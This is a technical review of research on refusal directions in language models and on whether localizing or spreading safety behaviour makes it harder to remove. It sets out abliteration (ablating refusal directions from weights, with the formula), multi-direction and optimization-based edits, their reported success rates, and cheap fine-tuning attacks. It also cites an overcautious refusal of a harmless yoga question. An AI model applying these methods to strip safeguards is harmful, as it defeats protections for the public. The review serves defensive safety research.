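# Is Localizing an Unwanted Disposition in an AI Model a Real Safety Gain?

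## What is the difference between localizing a disposition and eliminating it?

As a language model learns to continue text, it picks up tendencies and knowledge that its developers may not want, such as a readiness to flatter or facts about dangerous pathogens. Developers can try to eliminate an unwanted tendency or piece of knowledge, so that restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never learned it. They can also localize it by making it depend on a small identifiable part of the model, or on certain contexts, where they can monitor it and switch it off. Localization usually takes less work. People disagree about whether it makes a model safer or only gives someone else a way to bring out the unwanted behavior.

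### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines them as parameters for the strength of the connections between a network's nodes. Pretraining sets them using a very large body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model refuse harmful requests. When the model runs, its weights stay fixed, and it uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, which change with each prompt.

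Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, which stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different pieces of information can occupy different parts of the space.

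A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to take a difference of means. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group's activations at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position, and the paper chose among them by testing each on separate instructions. Testing was necessary because a difference of means shows that the model's activations differ between two groups of inputs, but not that this difference drives any behaviour.

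### Ablation and steering, with numbers

A two-dimensional example shows how researchers use a direction. Suppose formal prompts produce an average activation of (5, 5) and casual prompts an average of (2, 1). The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt has activation h = (4, 2), its component along this direction is h · u = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.

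Ablation subtracts from h its projection on the unit direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new reading is 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αr

With α = 1 the activation becomes (7, 6) and the reading rises from 4 to 9. With α = −1 it becomes (1, −2) and the reading falls to −1. For a given α, steering shifts every input's reading by the same amount, whereas ablation sets every reading to zero.

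After ablation, the formal average and the casual average both land on (0.8, −0.6), so comparing averages no longer separates the two groups. But individual prompts may still differ in ways that the averages miss. Later layers can also rebuild the distinction, so researchers usually ablate at every layer, while steering often acts at only one. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) repeat the search on the altered model because, they note, removing one direction can shift the group averages and expose another. Arditi and colleagues show that ablation can also be done by an equivalent edit to the weights, which stops any layer from writing along the direction.

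These two operations are the standard way to test whether a behaviour depends on some part of a model. The part is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues tested necessity for refusal on 100 harmful instructions and sufficiency on 100 harmless ones. They report that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient in each of 13 open chat models.

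Tests of necessity and sufficiency can each mislead on their own. Damaging a part that everything relies on will also stop the behaviour, so a claim of necessity needs a check that the rest of the model still works. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a clean case in image classifiers, where ablating the features tied to one class cut accuracy on that class by more than 80% but changed accuracy on the other classes by no more than 1%. Tests of sufficiency can mislead because a strong push along a direction can produce a behaviour that the model ordinarily reaches by another route.

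### Dispositions, capabilities and knowledge

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A capability is something the model can do, and how well it can do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which calls dispositions propensities, separates the two by how they relate to success. More capability does not hurt, so the chance of success on a task follows a rising curve, P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so the model does well when its propensity falls within a band in the middle.

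Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. So a developer can change a disposition without changing the underlying ability, which is roughly what safety training does. Bengio and colleagues define alignment itself as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

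Removing knowledge may be different from eliminating a disposition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data and obtained models that stayed ignorant under heavy fine-tuning. But when they examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests needs no precise facts and can arise from almost anything. If they are right, evidence that developers can remove knowledge does not show that they can eliminate dispositions.

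### Suppression and elimination

A suppressed behaviour does not appear by default, but what produces it remains in the model. Jain and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay unchanged. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making a trained model forget, adds a level between suppression and true removal, where the model's internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but the knowledge may still be partly recoverable.

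A model's outputs are not enough to distinguish these levels. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a small model that reports which attributes are present in an input. Training suppressed the report for one attribute, and the experimenters then tested whether the model could still detect it by changing a single number, that output's bias. The paper concludes that a small output, a recoverable signal and a weakened internal contribution are three separate outcomes, and that a test for one does not show whether the others occurred.

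Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the strictest definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

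where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the true answer been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this for a real model, and Deeb and Roger concede that safety may need less: it might be enough for the information to be sufficiently hard to reach.

Researchers usually judge elimination by comparing a treated model with one whose training data was filtered to exclude the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text, and these resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. But filters miss documents, and a filtered model can still use a dangerous fact that someone puts in the prompt. Filtering also doesn't set an upper limit on resistance, since a developer can train a model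 to be bad at a subject, and that model may then be harder to teach than one that never encountered the subject.

### What is it that is localized?

Localization describes where a trait is in the model, while suppression and elimination describe what has happened to it. A localized trait can still be fully active. Localization can also be a step toward elimination if the developer then deletes the small part of the model that holds the trait, though much depends on what exactly that part contains.

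The localized disposition may be a safeguard, such as refusal. If refusal depends on one direction, anyone who can ablate that direction can produce a model that no longer refuses but is otherwise much the same. Arditi and colleagues therefore present their finding as a sign that safety fine-tuning is brittle.

It may instead be the unwanted knowledge or trait itself. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to do this deliberately. They reserve some of a model's components for an unwanted subject, train only those components on text labelled as belonging to that subject, and set them to zero when training ends. In one experiment, they trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The reserved part was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

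When a small part of a model carries a safeguard or dangerous knowledge, someone can remove that part and keep the rest of the model. This makes a localized safeguard easier for an attacker to remove, but it also lets a developer remove localized dangerous knowledge before an attacker can use it. The developer has to delete the part before release, and the localization has to be complete, since any knowledge that leaked into other weights survives the deletion. A model released with the part intact may be easier to exploit because the dangerous knowledge is easier to find.

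An unlearning method that hides knowledge without erasing it adds a mechanism that suppresses that knowledge, and the mechanism may be small. If it is, it has the same weakness as a localized safeguard, because a slight change can remove it and bring all the knowledge back.

### Recovery rate and relearning cost

To find out what remains in a treated model, researchers train it again and watch what returns. Two yardsticks are in common use.

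Recovery rate comes from Deeb and Roger. They divide a set of unrelated facts into five groups of 157, apply unlearning to all five, retrain the model on four of the groups, and test it on the fifth. Since the facts are independent, the retraining cannot teach the answers in the test; it can only undo a general habit of withholding them. They then calculate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the treated model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

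If the treated model scores 72% and the original 80%, the rate is 90%, and most of the knowledge was hidden. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so even a model that had lost all the knowledge would have a rate of about 31%. A high rate is strong evidence of hiding, but a low rate is weaker evidence of removal, because a method that hid each fact in a different place might pass the test with every fact still in the weights.

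Relearning cost is the amount of data, or the number of training steps, that returns a treated model to the level of an untreated one. Deeb and Roger object that this number has no natural baseline. If a capability returns after 500 steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether it was hidden or the model learned it afresh. Dividing by the relearning cost of a filtered model largely answers this objection. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes this comparison for medical knowledge in models with about a billion parameters. A filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Adding RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles the activations for a chosen subject, raised this to 0.15 million tokens, about 1.5 times as many. Repeated training against medical text during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as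 many as with filtering alone.

Token counts for relearning are informative mainly as ratios within one experiment. Shilov and colleagues, who used a smaller model and biology as the subject, needed 85 to 92 million tokens to undo filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi needed 100,000. A high count measures resistance to relearning, which is not quite the same as absence, because some methods slow fine-tuning without removing anything.

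### Who can do what to a model

An outsider who can only prompt a model cannot ablate, steer or retrain it. Suppressing the disposition may be enough against such an outsider under ordinary conditions, though a clever prompt sometimes elicits the suppressed behavior.

A model can relearn an unwanted disposition even when its weights stay with the provider, because a fine-tuning service lets customers submit training examples and use the adapted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's own service compromised the model's safety training for under $0.20.

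Anyone with full access to the weights can do everything described above, including ablation and direct edits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) holds that when the weights are public, removing safety training is far cheaper and cannot be reversed. The point about cost looks doubtful beside the twenty-cent attack, since the same work cites a price of just under $200 for a large open model. The point about irreversibility is stronger, because a provider can close a customer's account but cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and a proprietary model as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place. The developer of a proprietary model always has full access,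 so it can manipulate a localized trait directly, while customers mostly cannot as long as the weights stay secret.

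## How much of refusal depends on a few directions?

Refusal is the best-studied behaviour that depends on a small part of a language model. Researchers have localized a safeguard, not the knowledge or skill needed for a harmful answer.

### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction made the models refuse harmful instructions less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

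The equivalent edit to the weights replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − uuᵀW

where u is the unit refusal direction. Because uᵀu = 1, we get uᵀW′ = uᵀW − uᵀW = 0, so nothing that the new matrix writes has a component along u. This edit and its later refinements go by the name of abliteration. It requires no examples of harmful answers and no gradient-based training, so it is simpler than fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing.

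The size of the effect varied even in this first study. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used a classifier to count how many they complied with. The Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The three Llama 2 models complied with only 23%, 7% and 4% when run with their default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that in this case contains safety guidelines. Without it, they complied with 80%, 61% and 63%. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for open models. But the lower figures suggest that these models still had some way to refuse that the edit had not removed.

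### Is there really only one?

A difference of means gives only one direction per layer and token position, so it cannot find several directions at the same place. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent instead. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it until ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it changes little else. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than the difference of means, which evidently picks up more than refusal. Ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 56.7.

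They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Take N orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and form every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0

These combinations make up a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that any direction inside the cone would work as a refusal direction, and checked this by ablating 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. With more dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models.

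Orthogonal directions might still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two orthogonal refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, the model's activation along the other also fell in later layers, because those layers apply non-linear functions to the whole residual stream. They then required that ablating either direction leave the activation along the other unchanged at every layer, and found several directions that met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together removed more refusal than ablating the difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but every search used the same target answers, which came from models with the difference-of-means direction ablated or added. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the directions can be.

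Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and Sun that splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for refusing. If that is right, a model could still detect that a request is harmful after an edit has stopped it from refusing.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech. Others covered requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or treated it as a person, and one covered harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are orthogonal) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few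 pairs were close to orthogonal. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two broad reasons for refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt called for refusal because the model could not know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe, and each had a near-identical twin that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two reasons had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that each direction's projection onto the line midway between them is 0.92 to 0.95, and conclude that the shared part dominates. The second figure adds no evidence because it follows from the first. For a cosine of c, the projection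 is always √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for two orthogonal directions.

The test with classifiers is more informative. A classifier trained to tell unsafe prompts from their twins also separated the unknowable prompts from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unknowable prompts separated the unsafe prompts from their twins with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So the safety signal seems to contain much of what the two kinds of refusal share, while the knowledge signal seems more specialized.

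### Why one direction can be enough

A model may represent refusal in several dimensions and still stop refusing when someone ablates one of them. Whether it stops depends on how later layers use the representation.

Suppose harmless prompts have activation (0, 0), requests for help with crime have (3, 1) and hateful requests have (1, 3). The directions for the two kinds of refusal have a cosine similarity of 6/10 = 0.6, so they are clearly different. Suppose also that later layers produce a refusal whenever the two coordinates sum to more than 1. The coordinates sum to 4 for both kinds of request, so the model refuses both.

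Ablating the crime direction moves crime requests to (0, 0), and the model answers them. It moves hateful requests to (−0.8, 2.4), whose coordinates add up to 1.6, so the model still refuses those. Averaging the two kinds of request gives (2, 2), and ablating that direction instead moves crime requests to (1, −1) and hateful ones to (−1, 1). The coordinates now add up to 0 in both cases, and the model answers everything, because its decision depends only on that sum even though the representation has two dimensions.

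If later layers instead produce a refusal whenever either coordinate exceeds 0.5, the model still refuses both kinds of request after the second ablation, and an attacker has to ablate two directions.

The ablation results of Joad and colleagues mostly seem to fit the first rule. They pooled harmful prompts that the models had refused and measured the share that each model answered after a direction was ablated. In Gemma 2 9B, the share was below 5% for ten of the 11 individual directions and 14% for the other. It was 81% for a single direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the share was 39% for the best individual direction and 70% for the mixed one, and in Qwen 7B it was 74% and 87%.

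Adding directions gave even more uniform results. Almost any of the 11 pushed the model towards refusing everything, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. This is weaker evidence than the ablations because, at the strengths Joad and colleagues report, most directions caused the models to refuse over 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Near that ceiling, any refusal direction that works at all will look much like another.

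They explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as sums of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features was active across all the kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of features that all include the core.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions an intervention needs to control refusal. They ablated and added sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction had nearly as much effect as the larger sets. Three ways of computing the direction worked in Qwen and two in Llama, which fits the finding that many directions can control refusal.

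The result was very different when the prompt itself told the model to refuse every request. Ablating five directions did not reliably stop these refusals. It had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. The safety directions hardly affected these refusals either. Therefore, at least in these two small models, one dimension captures the refusal that safety training produces, but not every way a model can decline a request.

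In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that attackers gain from using several directions. They divided the activations of harmful prompts into 16 neighbouring regions, computed a direction for each, and searched for the best combination of two to seven to ablate. Ablating that combination worked better than ablating the single difference-of-means direction in all eight models they tested. Compliance with HarmBench requests rose only from 88% to 94% in Qwen 2.5 3B, but it rose from 15% to 88% in Llama 3 8B and from 0% to 59% in Llama 2 7B.

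Part of the combined method's gain may come from its search, which tried hundreds of combinations and scored them with a judge, while the direction it was compared with was a plain average. In Gemma 2 9B, the average reached 39% compliance, but one direction from the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues reached 92%, close to the best combination's 96%, so the average did badly mostly because it was a poor choice of direction. The result in Llama 3 8B is harder to explain this way, since the gradient search reached only 32%. In Llama 2 7B, going from four directions to seven with the same number of trials raised compliance from 46% to 59%. It seems that one good direction is enough in some models, while others have additional refusal mechanisms that an attacker must also disable.

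### Are newer models harder to edit?

The models in these studies are old by current standards, and their successors might be more resistant. The developer of a newer editing method has said that direction-based edits work poorly on the latest models. In November 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this on five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. The models in four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair was two smaller Qwen models.

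Young applied two classes of edit. Direction-based edits find one or more refusal directions and remove them from the weights. The optimization-based edit adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless prompts, while keeping the harmless-prompt outputs unchanged. All edits had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far they could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. Young then gave every model 972 harmful prompts and used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to label the refusals. He found and selected the edits using a separate set of prompts, but 44 of the 972 test prompts matched or nearly matched prompts in the dataset he drew that set from.

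The table gives the refusal rate of the newer release minus that of the older one, in percentage points. A positive number after an edit means the newer release refused more often than the older one. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small pair.

| Older and newer release | Unedited | After direction-based edits | After optimization-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
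| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more refusal after direction-based edits. After one such edit, the older model still refused 4% of the prompts and the newer one 65%. The optimization-based edit reduced the newer model's refusal to 11%, so it resisted only one class of edit. The contrast was larger in Gemma-4-31B, where the plain difference-of-means edit left refusal unchanged at 90% and the optimization-based edit reduced it to 0.6%. The Mistral pair shows the opposite of growing resistance, because the newer model refused much more than its predecessor before editing and about as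 often afterward.

These figures are less certain than they look. Young ran the optimization-based edit only once per model in the four larger pairs. On the small pair, he repeated all the edits with a different random seed, and the refusal rate shifted by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. The 14-point increase after the optimization-based edit disappeared. Young used this variation to estimate the uncertainty for the larger pairs. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was distinguishable from that variation under both statistical models he tried.

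The choice of prompts also affected the results. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model kept slightly more refusal than the older one, but only because of 200 prompts about malicious code that Young had compiled himself. It kept 49 points more refusal on those prompts and 7 points less on the public benchmarks. No person checked the judge's labels. A keyword count of stock refusal phrases differed from the judge's results by an average of 7 points per edited model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

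Even if a difference between releases is real, it may not come from better safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of an ablated direction. Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this rescaling. The correction lowered refusal further in all four models, by 20 points in Gemma-4-31B, but it also badly damaged that model's other abilities. The OLMo gap for that method stayed at 57 points, so rescaling explains little of it.

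In seven of the ten models Young tested, a refined edit that removes one direction left less refusal than an edit that removes four. The four-direction edit was a variant of the method of Piras and colleagues. Its narrower search may have made it less effective, so the result does not refute their work. But it shows that the quality of an edit can matter more than the number of directions it removes.

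Even if a search with a fixed budget fails to remove most of a model's refusals, an attacker may find an edit that removes more. Young tested eight edited models published by other people, and four of them refused less than his own best edit of the same model. A public edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, against 14% for Young's best, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, against 11%. On a set of capability tests, these public models scored within a point of the originals on average.

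### Differences between models and between kinds of harm

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, applied one direction-based procedure to 24 open models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They also found more variation than a single switch would suggest. Some models, such as Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, hardly changed, while Phi-4-mini and Llama Maverick stopped refusing across all kinds of harm. Model size did not predict the outcome. The type of safety training and the architecture were better predictors, though it is hard to separate such causes with 24 models that differ in many ways at once. The procedure was also the same for every model, and Young's experience with Gemma-4-31B suggests that a model unaffected by one edit may still be changed by another.

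Hadetskyi and colleagues derived their direction from cybersecurity prompts because they wanted a model that would help with authorized security testing but still refuse other harmful requests. Across the 24 models, refusal fell by an average of 16 points for cybercrime requests, 22 for misinformation, which was not the target, and 8 for copyright violations. The researchers suggest that refusal is weaker for some kinds of harm, so a smaller edit removes it.

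Hadetskyi and colleagues' most selective edit was to Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. On their own test prompts, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused all requests for explicit content and 75% of those about violence. On prompts from established benchmarks, the edit was much less selective, with refusal falling from 88% to 51% for cybercrime and from 98% to 74% for misinformation. The researchers work for a company that wants such models for offensive security, and they counted refusals by matching phrases, which Young's comparison shows is a weak method for edited models. Their result is still useful evidence that an edit can remove parts of refusal separately, at least in some models. A check that covers only one kind of harm could therefore miss an edit's effect on the others.

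### From safeguards to unwanted traits

A safeguard that depends on a few directions gives little protection once the weights are public. It hardly matters whether a model has one refusal direction or five, because an attacker can look for several or use an edit that needs none. Developers can try to spread refusal more widely, but a defence that stops one class of edit may do nothing against another.

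These findings don't yet establish whether concentrating an unwanted trait is dangerous or useful. Safety refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision, and many prompts seem to feed into a shared signal for it. A tendency to flatter, or knowledge about pathogens, may have no such signal, in which case no single ablation would remove it. The tests for refusal also measure only whether the edited model still refuses, so they can show that refusal was suppressed but not that it was eliminated.

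The abliteration results show that the abilities behind harmful answers are not in the refusal direction, because models can still produce such answers without it. When the edited models in Young's four larger pairs no longer refused, a second classifier judged 75% of their answers harmful. Experiments on refusal directions cannot show which weights produce this content, or whether those weights also form a small, separable set.

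## Does spreading refusal across more directions make it harder to remove?

If refusal is easy to remove because it depends on a few directions, it should be harder to remove from a model where it depends on many. Researchers have tried to build such models by changing the refusals a model learns from, by disabling parts of the model during training, and by adding safety data to pretraining. Most of these methods weaken the original attack of Arditi and colleagues, at least in some models. It is much less clear that they stop an attacker who adapts.

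### Longer and more varied refusals

Chat models usually refuse with a short stock sentence such as "I cannot provide advice on illegal activities". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instruction-answer pairs.

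They then ablated the single most damaging direction they could find in each model. This cut the original models' refusal rate on harmful prompts from 93%–100% to 14%–21%, while the retrained models still refused 91%–97%. Retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

Ablation also did more damage to the retrained models. The smallest lost 5 points on MMLU, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, nearly doubled. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal has become more intertwined with the model's general abilities. But ablation may miss the refusal because retrained models refuse later in the answer, rather than because refusal is spread across more directions. The ablated direction comes from activations at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary model is about to refuse and a retrained one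 is about to write a neutral overview. The experiment ablated only one direction at a time, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why uniform refusals might concentrate the mechanism. When a model learns to begin its answer with a token r, the gradient at the last layer is

g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the model's output vector for that token and Wp is the average of all its output vectors, weighted by the probabilities it currently assigns to them. If every refusal starts with "I", then w_r is the same in every example, and training pushes the activations in nearly the same direction each time. Different first words push them in different directions.

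Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank. Take a matrix M in which each row is the activation for one harmful prompt minus the average activation for harmless prompts. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the size of the matrix along its main directions, and its stable rank is

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ÷ σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line and k if they spread equally over k directions. A matrix with singular values of 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 110/100 = 1.1, although its ordinary rank is 3. For the first words of the refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. That gives 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if the refusals are split equally among 16 first words.

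In OLMo 2 1B, the stable rank of the activations for 60 harmful prompts was only about 1 to 3. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied first words had a higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal after ablation. Extended refusals also start with different words for different topics, so the same mechanism may explain part of their success. But Labunets did not test attacks that ablate several directions, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

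### Training with part of the model disabled

A more direct approach is to ablate the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Do and colleagues introduced this method, called ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every few steps and ablates it on some of the harmful examples.

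Later results with ReFAT have been mixed. Yu and colleagues found that their models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. Merchan and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that refused 21% to 24% of harmless prompts, up from 8% before training. MMLU's exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, which may explain some of the gap. Merchan and colleagues also updated all the weights, while the original method trained a small add-on. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

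Coalson and Hong extend the idea to many directions. In each of ten rounds, they find a refusal direction by gradient search, ablate it along with any found earlier, and retrain the model to refuse. In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions afterwards raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. When each round of training ablated only the newest direction, ablating all ten afterwards raised compliance to 97%. Apparently, if the earlier directions are available during training, the model keeps using them and never develops an independent way to refuse.

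An attacker can optimize a new direction instead of using the ten found in training. When Coalson and Hong did this against the finished Llama model, compliance rose to 17%, still far below the 93% for the undefended model. In three other models, compliance under the same attack was at most 1.5%. In Llama 3 8B, the defence did little against an attacker who writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. That attack succeeded at least 83% of the time.

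In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) spread refusal over neurons (hidden units in feed-forward layers) instead of directions. Their method, distributed safety alignment, estimates how much switching off each neuron would weaken refusal. It then keeps the 8,000 most important neurons off throughout training and switches off a random 15% of the others at each step (dropout), so the model has to learn to refuse with the neurons that remain.

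In Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that silences refusal neurons succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful prompts before this training and on 9 after it. But much of the improvement came simply from more refusal training. Plain fine-tuning, or training with only one of the two kinds of silencing, reduced the number to between 21 and 38.

The defence hardly affected direction ablation in the same model, which succeeded on 299 prompts before and 289 after. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Each neuron i adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector vᵢ to the residual stream, so the component of their total along the refusal direction u is

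a₁(u · v₁) + a₂(u · v₂) + …

If thousands of neurons contribute to this sum, silencing some of them changes it little, but ablating u sets it to zero. Refusal can therefore be spread over many neurons and still depend on one direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, successful ablations fell from 133 to 17, so the effect of spreading refusal over neurons depends on the model.

### Safety measures in pretraining

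The methods so far change a model that already exists. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether safety measures during pretraining make refusal harder to remove. It compares versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with different combinations of four measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting some of it as educational material, tagging text for harmfulness, and adding dialogues containing refusals. The version with all four measures lost the fewest refusals after ablation. A version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation but answered many of them afterwards.

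This fits the idea that a mixture of safety signals is harder to remove than a single one, but the evidence is thin. The test used only 50 harmful prompts per model, and Agnihotri and colleagues found their direction in an odd way. By their description, they averaged the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately, subtracted each group's average from its own activations, and took the main axis of the remaining variation. The subtraction removes the difference between the two averages, which is the usual refusal direction. The edit did reduce refusals in several models, so it affected something relevant. But it removed none of Qwen3's refusals, and it may have missed that model's refusal direction.

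### A controlled test

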